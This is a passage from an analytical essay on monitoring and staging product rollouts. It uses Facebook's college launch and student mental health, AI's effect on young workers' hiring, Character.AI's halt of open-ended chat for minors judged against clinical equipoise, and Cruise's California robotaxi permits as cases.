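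The board could also restart the count after each major change. This avoids mixing unlike products, but someone has to decide what counts as major, and a developer would have reason to call a change major only when the product's safety record was bad. At a pace of four releases in 105 days, a six-month count that restarted with each one would never finish. As a partial solution, the board could require fresh evidence of safety after a major change but carry over any harm signal until the developer had shown that the change removed the cause. This assumes that a new version is more likely to inherit an old problem than to fix it by accident, which seems reasonable when the two versions come from similar training.

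Finally, a regulator could limit the pace of updates. With a minimum of six months between releases, Anthropic could have released only one of its four models before December. The evidence gained may not be worth the delay if the next model is safer. The newest models did much better than GPT-4o in Transluce's tests, so a mandatory wait could have kept users on a more harmful model. An exception for urgent safety fixes would help, but developers and regulators would have to agree on what counted as one.

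A less strict limit would apply only to a sample of users. The developer could release new models as often as it liked, but would keep a randomly chosen group on each version for six months. At 1.2 million people per group, as in the earlier example of psychosis and mania, four versions would need 4.8 million people. That is less than half a percent of ChatGPT's weekly users but 16 to 27 percent of the estimated number of Claude users. The method also assumes that people will stay on an older model when a better one is available, and that the older model remains safe enough to offer. If the older model turned out to have a serious security flaw, the developer would have to move the group to a newer version, and the follow-up would end early.

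## Facebook, young workers and harms that appear late

Keeping some users on one chatbot model for six months would miss harms that take years to appear and harms to people who never use a chatbot. Researchers studying social media and employment have faced both problems. Facebook opened to its first students in February 2004, but a major study of whether its arrival harmed students' mental health appeared only in November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that same month, and economists still disagree about whether AI has made it harder for young people to find work.

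### Facebook's launch, college by college

Facebook began at Harvard and spread to other American colleges before opening to the general public in September 2006. Students needed an email address from a participating college to join, so everyone at a college gained access at the same time. Most joined quickly, and by September 2005 about 85 percent of students at participating colleges had a profile.

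In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used this staggered launch as a natural experiment. They collected launch dates for 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of Facebook's front page, which listed the colleges that had joined. They combined the dates with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey that ran from 2000 to 2008. To protect the colleges' privacy, the survey's owner removed their names and gave the researchers only the semester of each launch, which sorted the colleges into four groups, from spring 2004 to autumn 2005.

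The survey did not record who used Facebook, so the researchers compared colleges instead of individuals. Suppose an index of poor mental health rises by 0.12 at colleges that have just received Facebook and by 0.04 at colleges still waiting for it. The 0.04 reflects whatever was affecting students everywhere, such as the economy. Subtracting it leaves 0.08 as the estimated effect of Facebook. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both sets of colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook.

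Braghieri and colleagues estimated that Facebook's arrival worsened the mental health index by 0.085 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.15. That is about 22 percent of the effect of losing a job, or equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25 to 27 percent. The effect grew with exposure, and five semesters of access raised a student's chance of a depression diagnosis by about 32 percent.

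The researchers also calculated that Facebook could account for about 24 percent of the rise in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019. This figure is much less certain because it assumes, among other things, that Facebook's effects do not accumulate, and the study's results suggest that they do.

### Objections to the study

Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, thinks the study is better than most social media research but isn't convinced by it. Eckles, who has worked for Facebook and Twitter, notes that Facebook did not choose colleges at random. It started with elite universities, gave priority to campuses where it expected competition, and reached many community colleges last. Even before Facebook existed, students at the first colleges to get it had worse mental health than students at the last, by about as much as the estimated effect. A constant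 difference is easy to subtract, but mental health at Harvard and at a community college might also have been changing at different rates.

The result depends heavily on those two groups. Leaving out either the earliest or the latest colleges makes the effect statistically insignificant. Without the earliest colleges, the estimate falls from 0.085 to 0.059, although Eckles accepts that this difference may not be real. Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving out the earliest colleges could make the effect look too small, because students there had the longest exposure and may have been more vulnerable.

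The study partly addresses this objection. The groups showed no sign of diverging before Facebook arrived, though the estimates are imprecise enough to hide some divergence. A second analysis compared students at the same college who had had access to Facebook for different lengths of time. In early 2006, for example, a first-year student at Harvard had had access for one semester and a final-year student for more than three. This analysis also linked longer exposure to worse mental health.

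Together, the results are reasonable evidence that Facebook harmed some students in its early years. They are weaker evidence about social media today, because the original site had no news feed.

### Young workers after ChatGPT

In August 2025 three Stanford economists reported that employment was falling among young people in the jobs AI could affect most. They updated their results a year later. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, which cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. The economists ranked occupations by how far language models could automate their tasks and divided them into five groups.

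Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs in 2022, there would have been 110 in 2026 if those jobs had kept pace, but there were only 89. The gap is therefore:

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. The later gap of 19 percent arose mainly because companies hired fewer young people, so it does not mean that 19 percent of these workers lost their jobs. Total employment in the sample grew. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, which makes it less likely that the exposed occupations were simply in decline.

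Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap, and their own checks give reasons for caution. Among young people, employment in the most exposed occupations rose relative to the least exposed early in the pandemic, then fell relative to them from about mid-2020, well before ChatGPT appeared. In a related comparison of the most and least exposed groups, accounting for how many workers in each occupation had degrees halved the gap from 18 to 9 percentage points. They can't tell whether education is a rival explanation or part of how AI affects jobs, since AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 2 points in a national survey and 13 in the payroll data, although the two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services.

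The main rival explanation is remote work, which may make inexperienced staff harder to supervise and teach. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The jobs that people can do from home are mostly the same jobs that AI can affect, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Each measure on its own predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were junior. When Lambert and Schindler tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

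The timing also fits remote work better than AI as an explanation for the relative decline in junior hiring. The decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, according to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a post in Harvard economist David Deming's newsletter, Forked Lightning.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could with the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a decline. They attribute the disagreement to differences in the data. Lambert and Schindler used online résumés and job advertisements, and they caution that their results don't rule out a strong effect of AI on the labour market.

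Occupations where the AI and remote-work explanations make different predictions are the most informative. Bank tellers and receptionists can't easily work from home, but AI can do many of their tasks. Lawyers and family therapists can work from home, but their jobs are less exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found slower growth in jobs more exposed to AI, whether or not people could do them remotely. That is evidence against remote work as the whole explanation, though few occupations are highly exposed to AI but hard to do remotely, or the reverse.

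Other studies have found little or no effect. Lambert and Schindler cite Danish research by Humlum and Vestergaard, who linked surveys of AI use to employment records and found little change in earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no unusual rise in American graduates' unemployment in summer 2026. This does not necessarily contradict the payroll results, because a graduate who wanted to be a data analyst but works in a café counts as employed.

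### How long detection took

Detection lag is the time it takes for a harm to develop, for someone to record it, for someone to analyse the records, and for experts to agree on the cause.

| Part of the lag | Facebook and student mental health | AI and entry-level jobs |
|---|---|---|
| The harm develops | Grew over the five semesters studied | Large in the payroll data by 2024, still growing in June 2026 |
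| Someone records it | Up to six months, as the survey ran twice a year | About a month, as the payroll data are monthly |
| Someone analyses the records | About 17 years | About two months for the latest update |
| Experts agree on the cause | Still disputed in 2023 | Still disputed in September 2026 |

Most of the delay in the Facebook case came from analysis. The cleanest comparison required colleges that did not yet have Facebook, and almost none were left after autumn 2005, so the necessary survey responses existed by about the middle of that year. Facebook knew its own launch dates, and colleges were already asking students about their mental health, but no one was responsible for combining the two. Researchers later had to reconstruct the launch dates from old web pages.

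Statistical methods also improved in the meantime. An older method, applied semester by semester, showed no clear effect, partly because it compared colleges that had just received Facebook with colleges that already had it. If the harm was still growing at the earlier colleges, that comparison would understate the harm. An analyst in 2006 might therefore have missed the pattern over time, though a simpler version of the older method produced the headline estimate of 0.085.

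With payroll data, researchers can now record and analyse changes in employment within months, but this has not settled what causes them. Hawaii Public Radio's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (August 2026) quoted Brynjolfsson calling AI "part of the story" and reported that Deming was not convinced. More frequent data will not resolve this disagreement unless researchers also find a better comparison group.

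### Why a holdout group would miss these harms

A holdout group gives a fair comparison only if the product has no effect on people who don't use it. A student without a Facebook account could still feel left out if classmates organised their social lives there. Suppose Facebook worsened the mental health index by 0.09 among the 85 percent of students who joined and by 0.06 among the rest. The average student would be about 0.085 worse off, but comparing users with non-users would show a difference of only 0.03.

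Economists call such effects on other people spillovers. Braghieri and colleagues compared whole colleges, so their estimate includes any harm to students who never joined Facebook, but they could not measure that harm separately.

Spillovers matter even more for employment, because a job applicant can lose an opportunity to AI without using it. If OpenAI kept 1 percent of ChatGPT users on an older version, those users would still apply to the same employers as everyone else. Job losses from AI would affect both groups, so comparing them could show no difference even if many jobs disappeared.

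Comparing companies that use AI with companies that don't has similar problems. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that companies choose whether to adopt AI, that they may change their hiring before they adopt it, and that the effects can spread through the economy. A company that adopts AI might take customers from a rival and hire more staff while the rival cuts jobs. AI would then appear to create jobs even if the total number of jobs fell.

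No single developer causes the harm to young workers. An employer may use several companies' models and may base its hiring plans on what it expects AI in general to do. A monitoring board for one developer could not tell how much that developer's model had contributed, and halting the model would achieve little if employers could switch to a competitor's. A public body with access to economy-wide employment records would be better placed to monitor this harm, though it would still need a basis for comparison.

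### Releasing a product in random order

A stepped-wedge design, in which groups receive a product one after another in random order, as in the South Korean hospital trial, could have provided one. For Facebook, the 775 colleges could have formed four random groups of about 194:

| Group | Spring 2004 | Autumn 2004 | Spring 2005 | Autumn 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Facebook | Facebook | Facebook | Facebook |
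| B | Waiting | Facebook | Facebook | Facebook |
| C | Waiting | Waiting | Facebook | Facebook |
| D | Waiting | Waiting | Waiting | Facebook |

Each group would have contained both elite universities and community colleges, which would have removed Eckles's main objection. Because Facebook initially connected students only within their own college, most spillovers would have stayed inside each college, so the estimate would have included them.

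This design need not have delayed the average launch. Facebook was already expanding gradually, partly because its servers could not support every college at once. Some colleges would have received access later than they did, and others earlier. Facebook would have lost the freedom to rush to a campus ahead of a competitor, which could have seriously hurt a new company.

Measuring longer exposure would have required a longer delay. Group D would have had to wait until autumn 2006, a year longer than in the table, for the researchers to compare students who had used Facebook for five semesters with students who had never had it. The researchers would also have needed more reliable data, because colleges chose whether to take part in each round of the survey and on average only 37 percent of students responded.

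A similar design for chatbots would have been much harder to carry out. If American states had received access in eight random groups, three months apart, the last group would have waited 21 months and the average delay would have been ten and a half months. Remote work, interest rates and the pandemic's effects on education should have been similar, on average, in the early and late states. If young people's employment in exposed jobs had then fallen first where chatbots arrived first, AI would have been the likely cause.

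But there are only 50 states, and workers in the same state share a local economy. As a rough guide, a study of *N* workers, with *m* in each state, contains as much information as this number of independently assigned workers:

$$N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here ρ is the share of the variation in employment that comes from differences between states. With a million young workers, 20,000 in each state, and a ρ of 0.001, the effective sample size is about 48,000. Comparing each state with its own past would recover some of the lost information.

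Spillovers would also cross state borders. Companies with access to chatbots might take business from companies in waiting states, which would exaggerate the difference between the two groups of states. Employers in waiting states might stop hiring junior staff because they expected to have chatbots soon, which would hide the difference. People could also disguise their location online. Every developer would have to follow the same schedule, so the government would probably have to impose it. Even then, 21 months might be too short, because the gap in the payroll data was still widening after 43 months.

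A single developer could run a smaller version by offering a new business product to customers in random order. This could show whether companies hired fewer junior staff after receiving it. It would not show what happened at their competitors or how many jobs the economy lost overall.

### Early proxies for slow harms

A board that can't wait years for an answer will need a proxy, like the detection rate in MASAI. A product's effect on a slow harm has two parts:

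$$\text{effect on harm} = b \times \text{effect on proxy} + \text{effect by other routes}$$

Here *b* is how much the harm changes when the proxy changes by one unit. A proxy works well if the product affects the harm mainly through the proxy and leaves *b* unchanged. A proxy that predicted the harm in the past can still fail, because the product may alter the relationship between them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues, for example, cite research suggesting that AI can lead employers to advertise more jobs with less intention of filling them. Suppose a 10 percent rise in advertisements for junior jobs used to accompany an 8 percent rise in hiring. If AI leads employers to post 10 percent more advertisements while hiring 5 percent fewer people, a board relying on the old relationship would mistake the fall in hiring for a rise.

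Other quick measures of employment would also have misled a board. Layoff counts would have shown none of the gap, because young workers in exposed jobs left or lost them less often than before. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4 percent, which concealed the fall in employment among young workers. Base pay changed little. Hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 would have been the best early signal, but a board would have had to decide in advance to separate workers by age.

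In the Facebook study, self-reported symptoms were a better measure of harm than medical diagnoses. In a separate survey of more than 500 students, the study's index of poor mental health correlated fairly well with a standard depression questionnaire (0.66). After Facebook arrived, symptoms worsened, but the average increases in depression diagnoses, therapy and antidepressant use were not statistically significant. These measures rose clearly only among the students most at risk. A board that counted diagnoses across all students would probably have missed the harm.

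But reported symptoms could also have misled a board. If Facebook had made students more willing to discuss mental illness, reported symptoms would have risen without any change in their health. Braghieri and colleagues checked for this and found that students skipped mental health questions as often as before and were no more likely to report other stigmatised experiences, such as sexual assault. A board relying on self-reports could plan similar checks before a rollout begins.

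Hiring is itself a proxy for damage to people's careers, which appears more slowly. Lambert and Schindler warn that a lasting fall in junior hiring could harm a whole cohort and later leave companies short of experienced staff. But some young people may find equally good careers elsewhere, so the employment gap could overstate the damage. Nobody will know how well hiring predicts the career damage from AI until these workers are older.

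Short studies, including the trial of chatbot use and loneliness discussed in the next section, have a similar limitation. A study of Facebook that ended after one semester would have underestimated the harm, because it grew with exposure. If a board expects a harm to grow with exposure, it should set its early threshold below the level it would tolerate in the long run.

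## Companion chatbots for minors and whether a rollout may continue under uncertainty

Researchers took almost two decades to estimate Facebook's effect on students' mental health, but a company has to decide much sooner whether to keep offering a product. Character.AI lets people chat with characters played by a language model. In late 2025, it stopped teenagers from having open-ended conversations with these characters, although no trial had shown whether the conversations did teenagers more harm than good.

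Equipoise is the principle that a clinical trial may fairly give patients either of two treatments while experts don't know which is better. A company could try to use the same principle to defend keeping a chatbot available while experts disagree about its effects.

### The Character.AI case

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021 and opened it to the public in September 2022. Its users create most of the characters, which include celebrities, cartoon figures and self-described therapists.

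In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the company failed to prevent an inappropriate relationship between her son and a chatbot, and that the platform did not respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Kentucky sued the company in January 2026, and the state Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) repeats Garcia's account that her son became withdrawn within a month or two of starting to use the service.

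That timing is consistent with harm, but a teenager whose mental health is already getting worse may turn to a chatbot for comfort. No court decided between these explanations, because the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others on undisclosed terms.

The Kentucky complaint also describes the death of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old, in November 2023, three months before Setzer's. Her family did not sue until September 2025. A board that relied on lawsuits to detect harm would have learned of her death 22 months after it happened.

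On the day Garcia sued, the company announced changes meant to stop its chatbots from having sexual conversations with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a year later, on 29 October 2025, the company promised to end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it would limit these chats to two hours a day and gradually reduce the limit. Teenagers could still use the characters to make videos and stories.

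According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the company said it was responding to news reports and to regulators' questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Its concern was therefore with the product itself, not only with filter failures. But it published no threshold for the halt and no criteria for ending it.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, when it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. Teenagers had made up only about a tenth of its users, so losing them may not have been the main reason. In early December, Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform, subject to a court hearing on 7 and 8 December. Forty-two state attorneys general had objected to transferring users' chat histories, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app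 and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). More than 2 million of the accounts belonged to minors. Character.AI replied in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer would receive no accounts or data of under-18s. This protects minors' privacy but also prevents the new owner from using those records to study how the chatbots had affected them.

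### Halting a release for one group

A trial board that sees a danger to some patients can recommend excluding them and continuing with the rest. Character.AI did something similar with its own product when it halted access for minors, the users it was most worried about. Adults who found the chatbots helpful could keep using them.

A halt of this kind works only if the company can tell who belongs to the group. Kentucky alleges that until late 2025 Character.AI accepted whatever birth date a user entered. In a Verge interview that appears in techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, Karandeep Anand, then the company's chief executive, said that fewer than 10 percent of users reported being under 18, and that the company could not learn the real number until it began using software to estimate ages. Kentucky also alleges that children could still get into open-ended chats after the halt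 by giving a false birth date. Those children would also distort the monitoring, because the company would count any harm to them as harm to adults.

Some teenagers will move to another chatbot. Anand said that earlier restrictions had already driven minors to less safe platforms. He had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. A board that monitored only Character.AI would record their departure as a success.

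Other companies chose different limits. The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors* reports that in January 2026 Meta announced it would close its AI characters to teenagers until a revised version was ready. Teenagers could still use its general assistant. Meta named a condition for restarting but would decide for itself when that condition was met. OpenAI halted nothing and in August began offering teenagers a separate version of ChatGPT with extra protections, as ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) reports.

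Character.AI's halt was also a poor source of evidence. The company removed open-ended chat for all known minors at about the same time, so no comparable group kept it. Researchers could still compare users just under 18 with users just over 18, who are much alike except in their access to the chatbots. The researchers would need users' reliable ages and health information, and would have to account for other changes at 18, such as leaving school. The result would apply to 17-year-olds and might not hold for 13-year-olds.

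### What controlled trials have found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the best-known trial of chatbot use and wellbeing, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions (text, a neutral voice, or a voice designed to be emotionally engaging) and one of three types of conversation (any topic, a daily personal question, or a daily impersonal question), for nine conditions in total.

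Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages other parts of life.

| Comparison | Result | Did random assignment create the groups? |
|---|---|---|
| End of the trial with the start | Slightly less lonely, but also less social | No, because everyone used the chatbot |
| Voice with text | Less lonely and less dependent at the same daily use | Yes |
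| Personal topics with free choice | Lonelier but less dependent at the same daily use | Yes |
| Heavier with lighter users | Lonelier, less social, more dependent, more problematic use | No, because people chose how long to chat |

The fall in loneliness is weak evidence of a benefit because the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the change of season could explain the fall. The worse results among heavy users are weak evidence of harm, because a person who became lonelier that month for some other reason may have chatted more.

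Even the randomised comparisons need care. People talked to the engaging voice version for an average of 6.2 minutes a day and typed to the text version for 4.4, so the researchers adjusted their results for time spent. But the version people were given affected how long they used it. People who type to a chatbot for ten minutes a day may differ from those who talk to one for ten minutes, and random assignment doesn't make those two groups comparable.

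The trial gives little guidance about teenagers on Character.AI. Its participants were 40 years old on average, and 72 percent had never used a companion chatbot. They used ChatGPT for an average of about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, whereas Character.AI's temporary limit for minors was two hours. The trial was also too small to measure rare harms. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. At that rate, one or two of the trial's participants would show them.

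Other trials fill some of these gaps. In one reported in 2025, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with a companion chatbot or, as a control, playing word games. They found no significant overall effect on social health. In another trial reported that year, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth gave 210 adults with mental health problems either immediate access to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, or a place on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen more in the Therabot group. But clinicians had helped develop Therabot and staff monitored its conversations, so the result is not evidence that an unsupervised companion is safe.

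None of these trials set out to study minors. A 2025 experiment by Pilyoung Kim and colleagues did include 284 children aged 11 to 15, each paired with a parent, but the children only read sample conversations. They more often preferred a chatbot that spoke like a caring friend to one that stressed it was a machine. Children with that preference tended to report more stress and anxiety and weaker relationships with family and friends. The most vulnerable teenagers may therefore be the most attracted to companion chatbots, but the experiment can't show whether months of use would help or harm them. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for children, accepts that Character.AI might relieve loneliness but cautions against treating this as established.

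### Equipoise in medical trials

Experts therefore have good reason to be uncertain, and equipoise is medicine's best-known account of what is permissible under uncertainty. A doctor owes each patient the best available care, but in a randomised trial chance decides which treatment the patient gets. The legal scholar Charles Fried argued in his 1974 book *Medical Experimentation* that a doctor can enrol a patient in good conscience only if the doctor is truly uncertain which treatment would be better for that patient.

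Such uncertainty rarely lasts. If seven of the first ten patients recover on the new drug and four of ten on the old one, many doctors will begin to favour the new drug, though the difference could easily be due to chance. They would then have to leave the trial before it had shown which drug was better.

In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987), the philosopher Benjamin Freedman proposed a sturdier version of equipoise, based on honest disagreement in the expert community. A doctor who prefers one treatment can still enrol patients if equally competent colleagues prefer the other. Freedman also required the trial to be designed so that its result could be expected to settle the disagreement.

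Franklin Miller and Howard Brody rejected the whole approach in *A Critique of Clinical Equipoise* (2003). They argued that it confuses treatment, which is meant to benefit the patient, with research, which is meant to produce knowledge that will help others. Suppose a company wants to compare a new hay fever drug with a placebo, although good hay fever drugs exist. Equipoise seems to forbid the trial, because no expert thinks the placebo is the better treatment. But a week of sneezing does little harm, and adults can agree to it. Miller and Brody held that researchers must avoid exploiting people, which means asking a worthwhile question, keeping the risks reasonable and getting informed consent. Defenders of equipoise reply that doctors still owe patients good care when they become researchers.

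### Whether equipoise can justify a rollout

A company that wanted to keep offering companion chatbots to teenagers could argue as follows:

1. Experts disagree about whether these chatbots do teenagers more good than harm.
2. When experts disagree about which of two options is better, it is fair to give people either one.
3. The company may therefore keep offering the chatbots until the experts agree.

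The second step omits Freedman's requirement that the trial be able to settle the disagreement. He was justifying a temporary study, whereas an ordinary rollout has no control group and no deadline for answering the question. Character.AI offered open-ended chat to minors for three years without producing a reliable estimate of its effect on them. If uncertainty alone justified continuing, a company would have a reason not to investigate.

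Trial participants also agree to take part after researchers have explained the uncertainty. For a child, researchers normally need a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's own agreement, and opening an account is not a substitute for either. The Kentucky complaint repeats the claim in Garcia's lawsuit that Setzer's parents, like most parents, had never heard of large language models. Character.AI displayed disclaimers that its characters were not real, but Kentucky alleges that the chatbots sometimes contradicted these disclaimers and that the company gave no clear warning of psychological harm.

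The experts may disagree about the effect on the average teenager, but the benefits and harms fall on different teenagers. Suppose a chatbot makes 100,000 teenagers a little less lonely and pushes 50 into a suicidal crisis. Experts could disagree about whether that is a good result overall, but hardly anyone would think the chatbot was a good choice for those 50. Trial investigators exclude patients known to be at high risk. A company that can't identify such users beforehand can at least exclude a broader group that probably includes many of them, as Character.AI did.

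Finally, equipoise involves comparing two options, and the alternative to the chatbot isn't clear. Trial investigators can usually compare a new drug with the standard treatment. A lonely 14-year-old without the chatbot might talk to a friend, see a counsellor, use a different chatbot or sit alone. Experts might be confident that a counsellor is better than Character.AI but unsure whether sitting alone is. Many teenagers can't get a counsellor, so whether equipoise exists would depend on what help is available locally.

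The company's argument still fails under Miller and Brody's view, which drops the requirement of expert uncertainty but keeps the requirements of consent, reasonable risk and useful knowledge. An ordinary rollout to children does not meet at least the consent and useful knowledge requirements.

### The case against waiting

These gaps don't show that a company must withdraw a chatbot whenever experts are unsure. The evidence that a halt would help teenagers is as thin as the evidence that it would hurt them. If companion chatbots relieve loneliness, a ban would withhold that relief from teenagers with few alternatives. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist quoted in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, feared that suddenly losing the chatbots could put some teenagers who are attached to them at risk. Society also lets companies sell books, games and films to teenagers without first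 running a trial, although some of these probably upset a few teenagers badly.

People may also be too suspicious of the experiments that could resolve the uncertainty. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, by Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2019), reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Participants were told about a decision-maker who either introduced one policy for everyone or randomly assigned people to one of two policies to see which worked better. In one example, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist, and could print it on their badges or hang it on the wall. Participants often found either policy acceptable on its own but objected to the experiment comparing them. This makes little sense if nobody knows which policy is better, because introducing one untested policy exposes everyone to the same uncertainty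 and the hospital learns nothing from it.

Other researchers have questioned how general this reaction is. Robert Mislavsky and colleagues found that people disliked a company's experiment no more than its worst condition. Each finding may hold for different examples. But Meyer and colleagues chose policies that people found unobjectionable, and many parents would object to an intimate chatbot for children whether or not anyone was testing it.

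The finding still matters for a staged rollout. If a company gave a new chatbot to a random half of the teenagers whose parents had agreed and put the other half on a three-month waiting list, critics might accuse it of experimenting on children. But giving the chatbot to all of them at once would expose twice as many teenagers and leave no comparison group. The waiting-list design is easier to defend if researchers have first found the chatbot reasonably safe in adults.

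### New technology as an experiment on society

Kentucky's complaint calls Character.AI's release an "uncontrolled experiment" and quotes Shazeer describing the product as "experimental science" in a 2023 interview. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that introducing a technology amounts to a social experiment when people have too little experience of it to know its risks and benefits. His 2016 article *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* proposes 16 conditions for conducting such experiments responsibly, based on principles from medical ethics. The table paraphrases eight of them and applies them to minors on Character.AI.

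| Condition | Character.AI |
|---|---|
| There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks | The company could have begun with a supervised study of adults |
| The experimenters monitor the risks | The company did not know how many minors were using its product |
| They expand gradually | Shazeer said in 2023 that he wanted to "launch as fast as we can" |
| They are able and willing to stop | The company ended open-ended chat for minors 13 months after Garcia sued |
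| The people affected are informed | The disclaimers said that the characters were not real, but Kentucky alleges that there was no clear warning of psychological harm |
| They can withdraw | Anyone could close the app, but emotional dependence may make that difficult |
| Vulnerable people stay out or get extra protection | Kentucky alleges that restrictions for minors relied on the age users gave |
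| Harm is reversible, or victims receive compensation | The company settled five lawsuits, but later claimants may recover little from a bankrupt company |

Character.AI did worst on gradual expansion and the protection of vulnerable people. It did better on willingness to stop, though the halt came late.

Van de Poel's approach suits AI better than equipoise in one respect. A technology can affect people who never use it, as Facebook may have affected students without accounts, and a company can't get consent from all of them. His conditions therefore include approval by a democratically legitimate body, which Character.AI's release did not have. But the framework sets no numerical thresholds, so two boards could apply it to the same product and reach different decisions. Many popular apps would also fail several of the conditions, and requiring public approval for all of them would be slow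 and expensive. It seems reasonable to apply the conditions most strictly where the possible harm is severe and the users are children.

For companion chatbots, a board could make minors a separate, later stage of the rollout. The developer would first have to monitor adult users for several months, show that its age checks worked, and run a trial with teenagers whose parents had agreed. Companies develop many drugs in roughly this way, and as a result doctors have often had to prescribe children drugs tested only in adults. A chatbot developer could likewise decide that a trial with teenagers was not worth the expense, and teenagers who claimed to be adults would go on using a product never tested on people their age.

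## Cruise robotaxis and a regulator that could suspend permits

Character.AI decided for itself when to stop offering open-ended chat to teenagers, whereas driverless taxi companies in California need permits that state officials can suspend. In October 2023, officials suspended the permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary with a few hundred cars in San Francisco, three weeks after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian along the street.

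### California's permit stages

Two agencies controlled the rollout. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided whether a company's cars could use public roads, first for testing with a safety driver, then for testing without one, and finally for commercial use, which it calls deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decided whether the cars could carry passengers. Companies could charge fares in its deployment programmes but not in its pilot programmes.

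Companies applied to move from one permit stage to the next. According to CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), a company that wanted to charge for driverless rides needed a DMV deployment permit and a passenger safety plan. To add hours, streets, speeds or weather conditions, it had to submit a revised plan, which CPUC staff checked for completeness and reasonableness. The California Assembly Transportation Committee counted 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver, six that had received a permit for driverless testing, and three that had received a permit for driverless deployment.

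By early 2023 Cruise could charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco between 10 pm and 6 am, and could offer free rides anywhere in the city at any time. It asked for permission to charge citywide at all hours. The city's transport agencies objected. Emergency calls had alerted them to 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars in the last seven months of 2022, most of them Cruise's, and some cars had blocked buses or fire engines. The city wanted the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to create measures of readiness, publish the data for 30 days before any expansion, keep paid driverless service out of downtown and peak hours, and let the fleet grow only in fixed steps.

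That would have been close to a staged rollout with endpoints. The existing stages depended on area, hours, fares and whether a driver was present, but they did not limit the number of cars, which largely determines how many people are exposed. CPUC staff replied that policy objections were not valid grounds for a protest. Cruise argued that the DMV was responsible for the cars' technical performance. Another 39 organisations and individuals supported the company, including groups representing blind and disabled people, who stood to gain from the service.

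The CPUC delayed its decision twice to get better incident data, according to ABC7 News' *Cruise, Waymo get green light to give paid rides 24/7*. On 10 August 2023 it approved the expansion and a similar request from Cruise's competitor Waymo by three votes to one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). It left the safety concerns to later rulemaking and noted that it could still suspend a company. San Francisco applied for a rehearing. In the application, SFCTA (2023), the county's transportation authority, objected that the commission had set no conditions to measure or reduce the risks, despite evidence that driverless cars had impeded first responders more than 50 times.

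### From expansion to suspension

On 17 August a Cruise car collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency, and the car's passenger was hurt. The next day the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while officials investigated that crash and others. Cruise agreed to run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, down from the 100 and 300 reported by California Globe (2023). In effect, the DMV moved the rollout back to an earlier stage without ending it.

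On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman on a pedestrian crossing, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Fortune (2024) reported that the car's software then misclassified the accident as a side-impact collision and tried to pull over with the woman still underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour, and she was severely injured.

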